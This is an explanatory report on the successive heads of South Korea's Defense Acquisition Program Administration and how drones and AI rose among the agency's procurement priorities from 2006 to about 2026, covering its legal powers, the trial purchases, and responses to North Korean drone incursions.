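# The heads of South Korea's Defense Acquisition Program Administration and their priorities on drones and AI

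## What the head of DAPA can decide, and who has held the post

The Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA) is the South Korean agency that develops and buys weapons for the armed forces and promotes the country's defence industry. It belongs to the Ministry of National Defense and opened on 1 January 2006. In 2023 it had 1,638 employees and a budget of 16.9 trillion won (about 12.4 billion US dollars). The president appoints its head, who ranks as a vice-minister, although DAPA's English pages call the post "minister" and some other English texts call it "commissioner".

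Fourteen people held the post in the two decades to November 2026. In that time, unmanned systems (aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels with no crew aboard) and artificial intelligence went from a minor part of the agency's work to near the top of its agenda. It is hard to say how much the heads contributed to this change, because presidents, defence ministers, foreign wars and North Korean drones also influenced the same programmes, and the law gives the head much less power over what the forces buy than the title suggests.

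### Why Roh Moo-hyun's government created the agency

Before 2006, a procurement office directly under the defence ministry bought the forces' weapons and equipment, according to *현직 청장들의 잇단 파격 발탁* (김, 2026) in the newspaper Segye Ilbo. After repeated corruption scandals over arms purchases, President Roh Moo-hyun ordered a reform in December 2003, and a committee in the prime minister's office worked on it from March 2004. The reform separated buying weapons from requesting them. By DAPA's own account, the government closed the acquisition offices of eight institutions, including the ministry, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the services, and merged their work into one agency. Lee Yong-cheol, a lawyer on Roh's staff who helped design the agency, became its first deputy head and, nineteen years later, its head.

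DAPA's founders wanted to limit officials' discretion. Under the Republic of Korea's *Defense Acquisition Program Act* (2006), officials must record the name, rank and opinion of everyone who takes part in a major decision. Staff, committee members and contractors sign integrity pledges, and the head may appoint ombudsmen to investigate complaints. Large decisions go to the Defense Acquisition Program Promotion Committee, which has up to 25 members. The National Assembly recommends up to four of them, and the head recommends up to three outside experts. At the end of 2015, the government added a supervision bureau inside DAPA with its own investigators and legal specialists, according to the law firm Shin & Kim.

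*한국군 국방획득체계의 문제점 및 개선방안*, a 2023 paper by 박, 심 and 최 of Konyang University, explains that DAPA at first handled both the medium-term plan for weapons and the budget. Separation thus left the defence minister with limited control over a plan meant to carry out his own policy. In December 2010 the ministry set up a committee to check the military's requests before they entered the plan, and a 2014 amendment put that check into law. Under the amended Act, the minister draws up the plan and the head of DAPA submits a request for it. The head therefore lost authority over the plan within the agency's first decade, well before small drones became urgent.

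### From requirement to delivery

DAPA cannot start a normal purchase, such as a new reconnaissance drone for the army, without a *requirement*, the formal military decision that the forces need a certain kind of weapon. The requirement sets the weapon's performance, the quantity and the date by which troops should have it. The army can only propose a requirement. Under Article 15 of the Act, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs decides on it after the Joint Chiefs deliberate. Since May 2018 the chairman has had to hear the views of the head of DAPA first, but the head has no veto. The Joint Chiefs' role was already growing before then. In 2012 the ministry wanted them to take over the assessments that each service chief was still making separately, according to *Joint Chiefs of Staff to take central role in arms procurement decision* (The Korea Times, 2012).

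The studies come next, and they have caused long delays. 박 and colleagues describe three that overlapped: a check of the requirement, done for the ministry by the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses; "prior research" into how to obtain the weapon; and a feasibility study before it enters the budget. The Defense Agency for Technology and Quality, which does the prior research, was reluctant to start on weapons whose requirement the ministry had not yet checked, and some programmes stalled for more than a year. If the check changed the requirement, the Joint Chiefs had to deliberate again.

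The government has since changed the order of these steps. Under 국방부's *방위사업법 시행규칙 일부개정령안* (2026), a defence ministry notice of May 2026, prior research and the ministry's check run together from 1 July 2026, before the Joint Chiefs decide. So far, any saving in years has only been forecast. Choi (2026) studied a 2025 pilot and found that the agencies still duplicated one another's analysis, worked to different timetables and connected poorly with core technology planning.

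Once the requirement is settled, Article 17 assigns the head the choice between developing the drone in South Korea and buying a finished one. The Promotion Committee deliberates on that choice, with the defence minister as chair and the head as vice-chair. Kang Shin-chul, a retired army general, has been chair since 22 September 2026. *강신철 국방장관 취임… "승리가 전략이고 정책"* (오, 2026), published by the news agency Newspim, reported his arrival as minister. The ministry can also change the committee's membership. Its draft decree, *방위사업법 시행령 일부개정령안* (국방부, 2026), moves one of the ministry's own seats to a new assistant minister, a post the ministry had created to support AI and advanced technology in defence.

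Budget decisions follow a similar path. The head ranks weapons programmes in a request for the medium-term plan, which the minister writes and the president approves. The head then drafts the yearly weapons budget within that plan and the minister's guidelines, and reports it to the minister. The government's budget authorities and the National Assembly review the budget after that, and the Assembly does make changes. In June 2025 its defence committee added about 99 billion won to a supplementary budget for the ministry and DAPA, largely for soldiers' meals and duty pay, according to Asia Business Daily's *Defense Committee Approves Supplementary Budget Bill with 9.91 Billion KRW Increase* (2025). The larger figure comes from the article's text; the headline has a misplaced decimal point.

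If the choice is development, the Agency for Defense Development (ADD), the state weapons laboratory under DAPA, or a company builds a prototype. Developmental tests check whether it performs as designed, and operational tests check whether troops can use it for the job. The armed forces and developers run these tests, but under Article 21 the defence minister writes the test plan and decides whether the weapon has passed. The head of DAPA therefore cannot meet a promised date for a drone unless the minister passes it.

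DAPA negotiates and signs the contract, for which the law favors domestic products, and checks quality until delivery. The committee still deliberates at this stage on which model to buy. According to DAPA's published goals, the whole process took 12 years as of 2021, and the agency aims to cut it to five by 2027.

*Rapid acquisition* means any route that shortens this sequence, for example by buying a few finished products for troops to try before a full requirement exists. The Act had a few narrow provisions for it early on. Prior research is not required when war, disaster or an overseas deployment makes the need urgent. Since 2009 the head has also had the power to launch model projects that use new technologies. But a battalion's trial of a few drones does not oblige the Joint Chiefs to write a requirement for a larger number.

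### What the head can move alone

The head's clearest power is over research. The 2018 text of the Act allows the head to choose which institute leads a project, give prototype work to companies, favour small firms, and prioritise strategically valuable weapons and core technology. In 2020 the National Assembly moved much of the law on research and industry support into separate Acts, which the Ministry of National Defense's *2020 Defence White Paper* (2020) lists. But the ministry also sets some of the terms for research. In 2017 it allowed exemptions from disciplinary action when core-technology projects fail, according to the Ministry of National Defense's *2018 Defense White Paper* (2018). This matters for AI because officials who fear punishment for failure will avoid unproven software.

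Under Article 22, the head may also improve a weapon that is already in service or in production without a new requirement, as long as its important operational performance stays much the same. Better image recognition on an existing drone might qualify, but turning that drone into an attack weapon almost certainly would not.

The head controls only some of the purchasing rules. Presidential decrees govern purchase procedures, and ministry ordinances govern research procedures. The head sets DAPA's internal regulations, including the way its project teams work, which Article 12 leaves to the head.

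The head of DAPA can assign staff and tell project teams what to work on day to day, but changing the agency's bureaus and posts requires a decree. The head has no seat in the cabinet, so a minister must submit it. When DAPA wanted to strengthen its work on space weapons and high-risk technology in 2021, the interior minister submitted the reorganisation, with the finance ministry's agreement. The draft decree, 행정안전부's *방위사업청과 그 소속기관 직제 일부개정령안* (2021), even specifies the conversion of two colonels' posts into civil-service posts.

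The same limit applies to ADD, DAPA's main source of drone and AI research. The head of DAPA can start a case against ADD's president but cannot decide the outcome. In August 2026 DAPA inspectors found that the president, Lee Geon-wan, had broken the law on public institutions. The vice defence minister chaired the hearing, the ministry requested the dismissal, and Lee left about eight months before his term ended, according to NewsTomato's *국방부, 윤석열정부 임명 국방과학연구소장 해임* (2026).

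The head has the most freedom in setting the public agenda. He reports plans to the president and answers questions at the National Assembly's yearly autumn audit. For instance, *"Korea's Defense Industry Is Irreplaceable" Declaration* (Kim, 2026) reported that in August 2026 DAPA presented the president with a plan that included rapid acquisition of AI and drones. Such announcements are good evidence of what a head wanted but weak evidence of what the forces later received, because other people make most of the decisions in between.

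### The fourteen heads

| Head | In office | Months | Background | Appointing president |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Jung-il | Jan 2006 – Jul 2006 | 7 | Retired army major general | Roh Moo-hyun |
| Lee Sun-hee | Aug 2006 – Mar 2008 | 19 | Retired air force brigadier general | Roh Moo-hyun |
| Yang Chi-gyu | Mar 2008 – Jan 2009 | 10 | Retired army major general | Lee Myung-bak |
| Byeon Moo-geun | Jan 2009 – Aug 2010 | 19 | Retired navy vice admiral | Lee Myung-bak |
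| Jang Soo-man | Aug 2010 – Feb 2011 | 6 | Career official | Lee Myung-bak |
| Noh Dae-lae | Mar 2011 – Mar 2013 | 24 | Career official | Lee Myung-bak |
| Lee Yong-geol | Spring 2013 – Nov 2014 | 19 | Career official | Park Geun-hye |
| Jang Myeong-jin | Nov 2014 – Jul 2017 | 32 | Weapons researcher at ADD | Park Geun-hye |
| Jeon Je-guk | Aug 2017 – Aug 2018 | 13 | Career official | Moon Jae-in |
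| Wang Jung-hong | Aug 2018 – Dec 2020 | 28 | Career official | Moon Jae-in |
| Kang Eun-ho | Dec 2020 – Jun 2022 | 18 | Career official, at DAPA from 2006 | Moon Jae-in |
| Eom Dong-hwan | Jun 2022 – Feb 2024 | 20 | Retired army brigadier general | Yoon Suk Yeol |
| Seok Jong-gun | Feb 2024 – Nov 2025 | 21 | Retired army major general | Yoon Suk Yeol |
| Lee Yong-cheol | From Nov 2025; nominated justice minister 6 Nov 2026 | 12 at nomination | Lawyer, DAPA's first deputy head | Lee Jae-myung |

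Official and press records support the recent dates. DAPA's official biography, *Eom, Donghwan*, gives 23 June 2022 as the day he took office. Janes' *DAPA appoints new chief as Seoul seeks boost in self-reliance* dates Wang's start to September 2018, which is consistent with an appointment on 31 August. 문 (2026), in *李, 법무장관에 '성남 라인' 이용철…안덕수 국세청장·최인호 정무수석 [종합]* described Lee Yong-cheol as still the head on the day of his nomination.

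Six of the fourteen heads were retired officers, six were career officials, one was a researcher and one was a lawyer. There is some overlap between these categories. Eom counts as an officer, but he had run DAPA's tank programme and its acquisition policy division and then led a technology centre at ADD, so he knew the agency from inside about as well as Kang did. All three of President Moon's choices were career officials, and both of President Yoon's were retired army generals.

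The thirteen completed tenures average 18 months. At the 2021 pace of 12 years, a weapons programme would span about eight heads. A drone programme that began in January 2014 and delivered in January 2026 would have had exactly eight, under four presidents. Even a programme that met the five-year target would span three or four. Few heads could therefore expect to see a normal programme through from requirement to delivery, and someone else had decided on most of what arrived during any tenure.

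The timing of the handovers makes it even harder to credit the heads with changes in DAPA's priorities. Every president since Roh has replaced the head already in office. Lee Myung-bak and Park did so within three weeks of taking office, Yoon in about six weeks, Moon in about ten, and Lee Jae-myung in just over five months. In those five cases, a new agenda at DAPA could just as easily have come from the president's office. The other eight handovers happened without a change of president, so they are a fairer test of what a head can change, though ministers and circumstances also changed in those years. Only one of the eight, from Eom to Seok in February 2024, came after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

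## From reconnaissance aircraft to trial purchases of small drones, 2006 to 2022

When DAPA opened in 2006, it took over a plan to buy the Global Hawk, an American reconnaissance drone that can fly at an altitude of about 20 kilometres for more than a day. South Korea had chosen the aircraft in 2003 and wanted it in service by 2009. The last of the four it bought arrived in September 2020, under DAPA's tenth head, Wang Jung-hong. That year DAPA also started buying small drones a few at a time for troops to try.

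### The dispute over the Global Hawk

The plan became more urgent because Seoul was due to take over wartime operational control from Washington in 2012 and wanted its own surveillance aircraft by then (The Korea Times, 2008). An international agreement on missile technology restricted the sale. Washington offered a government-to-government guarantee to get around the restriction, but by August 2008 South Korean officials were reviewing the purchase along with the rest of their defence reform plan.

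Price then became the main obstacle. Noh Dae-lae, then head of DAPA, said in Lee's *Seoul drops plan to buy Global Hawk UAV* (2012) that the US quote had risen from $442 million in September 2009 to $899 million in November 2011, against a DAPA budget of 485.4 billion won (about $433 million). A programme that exceeds its budget by more than 20 percent needs a new feasibility study, and Noh thought it impossible to ask the National Assembly for so much. He planned to let two rival aircraft, the Global Observer and the Phantom Eye, compete for the order. Breaking Defense's *Seoul Puts Global Hawk Deal On Ice, Drafts New Acquisition Plan* (2011) gave lower figures, $379 million rising to nearly $800 million, and reported that the manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, had already revised its offer but that this had not secured the deal.

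After Noh stopped the purchase, the forces still wanted a high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft, and DAPA returned to the Global Hawk under his successor, Lee Yong-geol. In 2013 it planned to spend about 900 billion won on four, nearly twice Noh's budget, according to Airforce Technology's *Global Hawk UAV*. A DAPA administrator told that year's parliamentary audit to expect a contract in 2014, and South Korea ordered the aircraft on that schedule, in Lee's last year as head. Shephard Media's *Republic of Korea buys four Global Hawks* valued the sale at $657.4 million, including two spare engines and ground equipment. That was about a quarter less than the 2011 quotation, so Noh's refusal may have saved money, although the two packages may have differed.

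Jang Myeong-jin and Jeon Je-guk each served their whole term at DAPA between the order and the first delivery. All four aircraft were due by June 2019, but the first landed on 23 December 2019, according to Kim (2020). The aircraft also had defects. Yang reported in *'Defective Global Hawk' to Receive Compensation... First Case of US FMS* that South Korea would receive 4.4 billion won from Northrop Grumman and about 1.2 billion from the US government. The two payments together were less than one percent of the purchase price.

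### Small drones and the first attempt at speed

In March and April 2014, South Koreans found three small camera-carrying drones that had crashed at Paju, on Baengnyeong Island and near Samcheok. The defence ministry traced them to North Korea. Such drones are cheap and designers can change them quickly, so DAPA's normal procurement process was too slow for buying either the drones or defences against them.

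DAPA already had a programme that was meant to be quicker, the "advanced concept technology demonstrations" it had begun in 2008. These were supposed to put mature South Korean technology into service within three years, after troops had judged its usefulness, but few of the products reached the forces. *Policy Suggestion for Institutional Development of Rapid Demonstration Program* (Seok, Park and Choi, 2025) reports that critics accused the programme of wasting tens of billions of won. The demonstrations continued until 2019, under eight heads of DAPA.

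### The trial purchases of 2020

Under Wang, DAPA replaced the demonstrations with the Rapid Demonstration Acquisition Project, which bought finished or nearly finished products from companies. In its 2020 white paper, the Ministry of National Defense described the idea as buying the minimum quantity needed for a trial. According to *A Study on the Selection Criteria for Target Project* (Choi and Byun, 2022), DAPA led the design of the scheme, in consultation with the ministry, the Joint Chiefs and the services. This is better evidence of the agency setting its own agenda than anything in the Global Hawk affair. But DAPA still needed a ministry ordinance, amended in January 2021, to allow a successful trial to count as grounds for an urgent requirement.

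Companies could propose products in 14 fields, including drones, autonomous systems and AI. DAPA chose the projects and put them out to tender, and the winning company had six months to deliver. Troops then tried the product for about six months, and military testers spent about eight weeks of that time checking its performance (Jeon and Lee, 2022, *A Study on the Development of a Rapid Demonstration Acquisition Project*). If the product proved useful, a service could ask the Joint Chiefs for a requirement, and an ordinary purchase would follow within three years.

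The first call, in 2020, drew 100 products, from which DAPA chose four. Yang's *Introduction of Vertical Takeoff and Landing Drones This Year* lists two vertical-takeoff drones, one for coastal surveillance and one for reconnaissance; a small long-range reconnaissance drone; and a portable anti-drone gun. The quantities were small. Korean Air, for example, agreed to supply six hybrid drones for the coastal project, according to Yu's *Korean Air Signs Military Supply Contract for Self-Developed 'Hybrid Drone'*.

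This first round cost about 4 billion won and the second about 26 billion, Yang reported that October in *Introducing Rifle-Firing Drones*. The second round included more weapons. DAPA wanted a drone that could fire a rifle at ground targets, a small drone for both reconnaissance and attack, a *loitering munition* (a drone that circles an area and then destroys its target by crashing into it), and a multipurpose unmanned ground vehicle. DAPA advertised 12 projects, although later studies count 11. In December 2020, the month Wang left, it signed contracts for the three attack drones. The Korea Times' *South Korea to deploy suicide UAVs, advanced attack drones on trial* (2020) said the trials would start within three to six months.

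Another contract from this round paid for a radar that detects very small drones and a jammer that disables them. It cost 4.84 billion won, according to Army Technology's *South Korea plans military pilot operation of anti-drone radar system*, just under the scheme's limit of 5 billion per project.

In September 2020, Wang's DAPA presented a larger drone programme, worth 2.7 trillion won over ten years, according to Aju Daily. DAPA would develop vertical take-off and attack drones with South Korean companies, and buy drones for reconnaissance, relaying communications, attack and mapping. That averages 270 billion won a year, nine times what the trials cost in 2020. Small drones had become a stated priority, but most of the money depended on later budgets and requirements.

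That same month Jang Won-jun, a researcher at a state economics institute, argued in *DAPA's 'Nominal Rapid Acquisition Project'* that the trial scheme was rapid in name only. Jang objected that it was small, excluded development work and hardly differed from the demonstrations it replaced. Even after a successful trial, the product went back into the ordinary process, and the company had no right to the follow-on order. In the United States, by contrast, a company that won a competition to build a prototype could receive the production contract without competing again.

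### What came of the trials

Jang's worry about follow-on orders proved justified. Of the 30 projects DAPA chose in 2020 and 2021, only one had led to a requirement by June 2022, when Jeon and Lee published their study. That project was the vertical take-off reconnaissance drone from the first round. DAPA signed the contract in July 2020, the drones arrived in December, and the army and marines tried them for six months. The Joint Chiefs approved a requirement in July 2021.

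The next stage was much slower. In September 2021 DAPA announced that the drones would monitor the coast from 2022, according to Giovanzanti's *South Korean military to deploy VTOL UAVs for coastal surveillance and reconnaissance*. Almost three years later, Yang's *Delayed Border Drones... Performance Upgrades Needed After Introduction* still described delays to the reconnaissance drones meant for the border and the coast.

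Many of the other projects had trouble before the troops could give an opinion. By December 2022, 16 of the 30 projects had missed the six-month delivery deadline, according to Yang's *DAPA Rapid Acquisition Project Ultimately Becomes a 'Delayed Project'*. The military had not received the loitering munition or the small reconnaissance and attack drone because they had failed to meet performance standards. It had also turned down five of a group of 12 products, including the coastal surveillance drones.

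DAPA's own ratings of 14 finished trials, listed in Bae (2023), *An Analysis of Operational Efficiency for the Rapid Demonstration Acquisition Project*, were mixed, with five high, four medium and five low. Of the six drone projects, two fell in each class. A vertical take-off drone for guarding the coast received a high rating. If it is the same drone that the military turned down, a high rating from DAPA did not guarantee that the services would want the product.

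Troops gave their highest satisfaction score to the multipurpose unmanned vehicle. But in September 2026 the government included only 3 percent of the funds requested for the forces' programme for such vehicles in its draft budget, according to Financial News' *Homegrown Unmanned Systems Neglected* (2026).

Part of the problem was a shortage of people to run trials. The army took part in 23 of the 30 projects and was the only service with a headquarters division for them. Its testers typically had one or two programmes each already, and sometimes checked only the main performance figures and left the rest to ordinary units. The navy passed its drone trial to the First Fleet. Jeon and Lee also warned that the army's test group, where Jeon worked, lacked suitable methods and tools for AI and autonomous machines. That would have made it hard to trust a favourable verdict on a product such as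 the army guard system among the 2021 projects, which used AI to analyse sound.

The order of the steps probably did more damage. Choi and Byun point out that in the American system the military approves a requirement before the rapid project starts. In South Korea, companies proposed the products, DAPA bought them, and the services decided only afterwards whether they wanted more. In August 2021, National Assembly researchers recommended that DAPA choose products the Joint Chiefs already wanted to field. *A Study on Establishing a Rapid Acquisition Process* (Jang, 2026) finds the same uncertainty in the scheme that followed. DAPA dropped the trial purchases in 2024 and kept only the projects that develop a prototype. Seok and colleagues attribute this to the small number of requirements, which the Assembly had criticised, and to a shortage of products that companies could deliver in six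 months.

### A law for riskier research

The legal basis for those development projects was the Defense Science and Technology Innovation Promotion Act. The government promulgated it on 31 March 2020, under Wang, and it took effect on 1 April 2021, under Kang Eun-ho. Earlier law treated research mainly as a step towards a particular weapon, but the new Act let DAPA pursue more speculative work.

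Its main instrument is the research agreement. Under an ordinary contract, DAPA pays a company for delivering what it promised. Under a research agreement, DAPA can fund the work before it is complete, as a contribution to the research rather than a price for the result. Seok and colleagues also note that DAPA can recover the money if a recipient breaks the agreement, and can charge up to five times any sum spent on something else. This arrangement is more realistic than a fixed promise of performance for an AI project, where nobody may know at the start whether an approach will work.

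The Korea Research Institute for Defense Technology Planning and Advancement opened in 2021 to plan and manage defence research. It is attached to the Defense Agency for Technology and Quality.

### Kang Eun-ho's agency and the ministry's AI decision

Before Kang succeeded Wang, he had run procurement planning and the guided-weapons programmes at DAPA, according to Janes. The defence industry wanted him to concentrate on sales. Jeon, an industry adviser, asked him in the opinion piece *Hope for the new DAPA chief* to promote exports, let companies lead development and tolerate honest failures, but did not mention drones or AI.

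Under Kang, DAPA continued the trial purchases and, in March 2021, loosened their rules by changing an internal guideline, which the head had the power to do. Projects could now cost more than 5 billion won if a committee agreed, and troops could try competing products side by side, beginning with a reconnaissance drone launched from a canister. DAPA also began settling tied bids by comparing the products' performance instead of drawing lots.

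The purchases stayed small. In May 2021 DAPA spent 831 million won on hydrogen-powered surveillance drones for the air force, Giovanzanti reported in *South Korean air force to acquire small hydrogen-powered UAVs*. That summer it ordered drones with six grenade launchers each for the army, according to Daum's *DAPA contracts get Korea attack drones*. The scheme's budget rose from 30.3 billion won in 2021 to 55.2 billion in 2022, but the whole increase was for follow-on production, so funding for new trials did not change.

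Judged by funding, space was a higher priority than drones at Kang's DAPA. On 8 September 2021 the agency set out a plan to make South Korea self-reliant in military space technology within ten years, with 16 trillion won in pledged funding, about six times the size of the drone programme announced under Wang. The plan included a technology roadmap, more research funding, new facilities and closer work with foreign companies (Grevatt, *South Korea outlines plan to grow space-defence capability*). A separate project on skills and jobs, announced the next day, covered AI and unmanned vehicles alongside space, semiconductors and robotics.

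The ministry decided on 28 July 2021, at a meeting chaired by Defence Minister Seo Wook, to field AI-based unmanned systems early. A task force of several agencies had been preparing the proposals since March. Yang's *Introduction of AI Unmanned Systems... Gradual Organizational Restructuring* lists officials from DAPA and ADD only as attendees. The ministry gave its own Defense Reform Office the job of getting AI, drones and robots into service quickly. It also planned a Defense Science and Technology Committee, chaired by the minister, as the highest decision-making body in the field. The Joint Chiefs, who decide requirements, were to include AI-based unmanned systems in their concept for joint operations.

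## Eom Dong-hwan and Seok Jong-gun: teaming, faster purchase and Chinese parts, 2022 to 2025

Eom Dong-hwan took over DAPA on 23 June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. President Yoon Suk Yeol's new administration, which appointed him, had promised in May to build an "AI Science and Technology Strong Force" and to create a procurement process that would bring civilian technology into the forces sooner, according to *Strategies for Promoting the Defense Industry through Facilitation of Rapid Acquisition*. Eom inherited the trial purchases of 2020 and 2021, many of them late, and the ministry's decision to field AI-based unmanned systems early.

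Eom held a doctorate in industrial engineering, according to his official DAPA biography. In his first speech he told staff that DAPA should lead *Defense Innovation 4.0*, the Yoon government's plan to reform the military around AI and unmanned systems. He also wanted to change practices that left active officials with too much personal responsibility and exposed them to investigations and audits, according to Yang's *Eom Dong-hwan, Director of Defense Acquisition Program Administration*.

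Six days later, on 29 June, DAPA held a forum on unmanned autonomy at Seoul National University. About 60 people attended, and speakers came from ADD, research institutes and the companies LIG Nex1 and Korean Air. Choi Ho-chun, the DAPA official in charge of future weapons, called the technology a potential game changer and wanted DAPA to lead cooperation on it, according to the government portal Smart City Korea. The forum was the fifth in a series, and DAPA's staff had almost certainly chosen the theme before Eom arrived.

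### Whose plan was Defense Innovation 4.0?

Eom wanted DAPA to lead Defense Innovation 4.0, but the plan belonged to the defence ministry. The "4.0" refers to the technologies of the "fourth industrial revolution" and to the fourth major overhaul since 1988, as counted in the Ministry of National Defense's *「Defense Innovation 4.0」Fostering Robust Armed Forces of AI Science and Technology*. A new government would probably have produced such a plan whoever ran DAPA. Yang Uk's *AI 드론봇, 유·무인 복합군으로 미래 위협 막아야* (2022) lists a defence reform for every president from Roh Moo-hyun to Moon Jae-in.

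On 10 August 2022 Defence Minister Lee Jong-sup set the plan's spending priorities. The first was the "three-axis system", which covers striking North Korean missiles before launch, intercepting them in flight and retaliating. The second was *manned-unmanned teaming*, in which crewed and uncrewed machines operate as one unit. Yang's *Defense Minister Lee Jong-seop* describes the units that would test it. An army brigade would combine unmanned combat vehicles and drones with attack helicopters, a navy flotilla would clear mines, and a fighter wing would try formations of fighters and stealthy unmanned aircraft. The marines would add obstacle-clearing robots to their landing vehicles. The ministry expected these trials to produce requirements, which DAPA could act on.

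The ministry published the plan in March 2023. It sorted defence technology into ten strategic fields and 30 narrower ones, according to Kim's *Analysis of the current status of development of core technologies* (2023). In April the ministry finalised a 15-year technology plan, the *국방과학기술혁신 기본계획 2023-2037* (2023). This plan's task force had held its sixth meeting in June 2022, the month Eom was appointed.

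### Eom's targets of October 2022

Eom gave his fullest account of DAPA's goals at the parliamentary audit on 13 October 2022. DAPA promised to demonstrate AI-supported teaming between crewed and uncrewed systems within five years. On land, this meant an uncrewed turret for the K9 howitzer, vehicles that drive and deploy themselves, and crewed and uncrewed guns firing together. At sea, crewed and uncrewed vessels would fight as a swarm, and ships would launch attack drones. In the air, a semi-autonomous stealthy wingman would fly with a crewed aircraft by 2027.

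Yang's *DAPA: "We Will Double Defense Industry Sales in 5 Years"* reports that the agency also wanted to cut the normal acquisition time from 12 years to seven. A separate "fast track", based on American practice, would put new technology into service within five years. DAPA aimed to raise South Korea from ninth to fifth in the world in defence technology, and to increase defence industry sales to 40 trillion won by 2027, more than double the 17.09 trillion of 2020. It also planned to start a technology investment fund in the first half of 2023 and to select 100 "defence innovation companies".

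The teaming targets closely resembled what the minister had announced two months earlier. The air force's pilot unit was already meant to test the same pairing of crewed aircraft and stealthy wingmen. Eom added dates and specific machines to the ministry's priority, so the results could be checked.

By 2026 the wingman was the most advanced of these projects. Korean Air had rolled out a prototype in February 2025, and it was due to fly in formation with a KA-1 control aircraft by 2027, according to BizHanKook's *Armed Forces Day Highlights 'Unmanned Assets'*. Because the KA-1 is a propeller aircraft, a successful flight would not show whether the wingman could keep up with the KF-21 fighter, one of the aircraft it is meant to accompany.

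The uncrewed howitzer was further behind. In October 2025 its manufacturer, Hanwha Aerospace, said it would unveil versions of the K9 that needed a smaller crew or none, according to Reuters' *S. Korea Shows Off Unmanned AI Weaponry* (2025). The unveiling was an exhibit at an arms fair, not a demonstration with troops. In July 2026 DAPA chose Hanwha's Arion-SMET as the forces' multipurpose unmanned vehicle, but teaming it with the K9 was still a plan, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aerospace's Arion-SMET Wins Military Multipurpose Unmanned Vehicle Project*.

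It is unclear how far the naval projects had progressed by then, or how close South Korea was to fifth place and 40 trillion won. The deadline for the sales target was still more than a year away.

The fast track did least to change how the forces bought drones. In December 2023, near the end of Eom's term, The Asia Business Daily's column *Rapid Weapon Acquisition Must Not Remain Just Words* argued that the government first had to remove duplicate evaluations. It recalled the 2011 audit, when Assembly members complained that the K9 had a 386- or 486-type computer while schoolchildren were using Pentiums. In June 2026 the defence ministry was still announcing legislation to let the forces test commercial products and field them quickly. Kim Hong-cheol, the deputy minister for policy, said that procurement "can no longer rely on traditional approaches", according to Inside Unmanned Systems'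 *South Korea to Acquire 20,000 Low-Cost Systems and Fast-Track K-Lucas Loitering Munition*. DAPA's published goal for normal purchases is now five years, compared with Eom's goal of seven.

### The North Korean drones of December 2022

On 26 December 2022, five North Korean drones crossed the border, and one flew over northern Seoul. South Korean forces fired more than 100 shots but did not bring down any of the drones, according to Daum's *Yoon threatens to suspend 2018 military pact with North*.

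Yoon responded the next day by telling his cabinet that he would bring forward an existing plan for a drone unit, according to PBS's *South Korea military apologizes for failing to shoot down North's drones*. The plan was modest. The army's Ground Operations Command had two drone battalions with a total of four companies, and the ministry meant to add three more.

On 4 January 2023 Yoon went further and ordered Lee Jong-sup to create a joint drone command. He also wanted mass production of small, hard-to-detect drones, faster work on stealth drones within the year, and a "drone killer" system to bring down intruders. The Washington Times (2023) reported that South Korea would send two or three drones north for each one that came south, which raised questions about the 1953 armistice. The officials who briefed Yoon that day came from the National Security Office, the ministry, the Joint Chiefs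 and ADD. Neither Daum nor the Washington Times mentions DAPA among them.

The ministry issued the decree for the Drone Operations Command on 27 June 2023. *Drone unit aims to counter North Korea's evolving air threats* (Jung, 2023) reported that the command would carry out reconnaissance and strikes, answer directly to the defence minister and probably open in September. The military was considering a base at Pocheon, near the border, where the city council complained that nobody had consulted residents. The head of DAPA had no formal part in this, although the command became an important customer for the drones his agency bought. In June 2026 the ministry decided to turn the command into a Defense Drone Headquarters, according to *S. Korea to field 20,000 drones, train 500,000 'drone warriors'* (Jeon, 2026).

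The incursion changed the forces' organisation faster than their equipment. Two days after it, the ministry pointed to the 560 billion won in its 2023–2027 plan that was for detecting, jamming and shooting down drones. Most of that money was probably planned before the incursion, since a five-year plan takes much longer than two days to prepare. Yang's *The Ministry of National Defense's Drone Measures with Low Success Rate* points out that the ministry had already promised in 2017 to speed up the plan's main weapon, a laser due in service in 2027.

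South Korea's own drones were also in poor condition. The military had about 710, of seven types. Some of the army corps' reconnaissance drones dated from 1999 and 2002, well past their 15-year service life, and the battalions' small drones crashed more often every year. The army had only three of the long-range Herons it had bought from Israel, and it used them to watch the west coast, which left the east almost uncovered. It planned to replace its old drones with larger aircraft but had no runways for them.

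DAPA was responsible for supplying equipment for the response, and it struggled to do so. In June 2022 it had advertised a combined radar and jamming system as world-class, but by December the forces had not deployed it. The ministry wanted to fill the gap with a portable system bought through DAPA's trial scheme, despite the scheme's record of late deliveries.

Experts also doubted that the detector would scale. The 230-kilometre border zone would need about 60 sets, one every four kilometres, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Senior Government Official from a Ministry Expresses Concerns After Consulting Private Experts*. Kang Wang-gu of the Korea Aerospace Research Institute thought DAPA could have reached its stated eight-kilometre range only by raising the radar's power or using longer wavelengths, either of which might interfere with other equipment.

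Eom therefore had a reason to move faster and the president's support. But the forces still needed working products, which neither a presidential order nor a new command could supply immediately. The military did expect to have some advanced small drones ready by the end of June 2023.

The new organisations of Eom's term also came from the ministry. In February 2023 it set up a temporary office for advanced strategic planning, led by a general, to make long-term policy on defence technology, and it planned a Defense AI Center for 2024. Eom had promised a dedicated organisation to strengthen South Korea's position in negotiating foreign purchases, but that had little to do with drones. There is much more evidence that the ministry wanted to reorganise around AI and unmanned systems than that DAPA did.

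### Seok Jong-gun and the plan to double the drones

Seok Jong-gun succeeded Eom on 19 February 2024, while Yoon was still president. Unlike Eom, he came from the Joint Chiefs, where he had been director of force planning. The president's office hoped he would get the ministry, the forces, DAPA and the companies to cooperate, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Appointed as Chief of Joint Chiefs of Staff Power Planning Division*. His planning experience suited the job, since many trial purchases had failed to lead to a requirement.

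Seok's stated goals were close to Eom's. Asian Defence Journal's *New Chief For South Korea's DAPA* reported that he promised "swift and flexible" acquisition of AI, drones, and space and cyber technology. He also promised more support for exports, so that South Korea could become the world's fourth-largest arms exporter by 2027.

DAPA presented its plan for 2024 on 8 March, 18 days after Seok took office. Grevatt (2024) reported that it included 650 billion won for strategic technologies, including AI and unmanned systems, with a target of 3.3 trillion won by 2027. Seok inherited most of this from Eom, because the government had prepared the plan's budget before the handover. The plan still organised military capability around the three-axis system.

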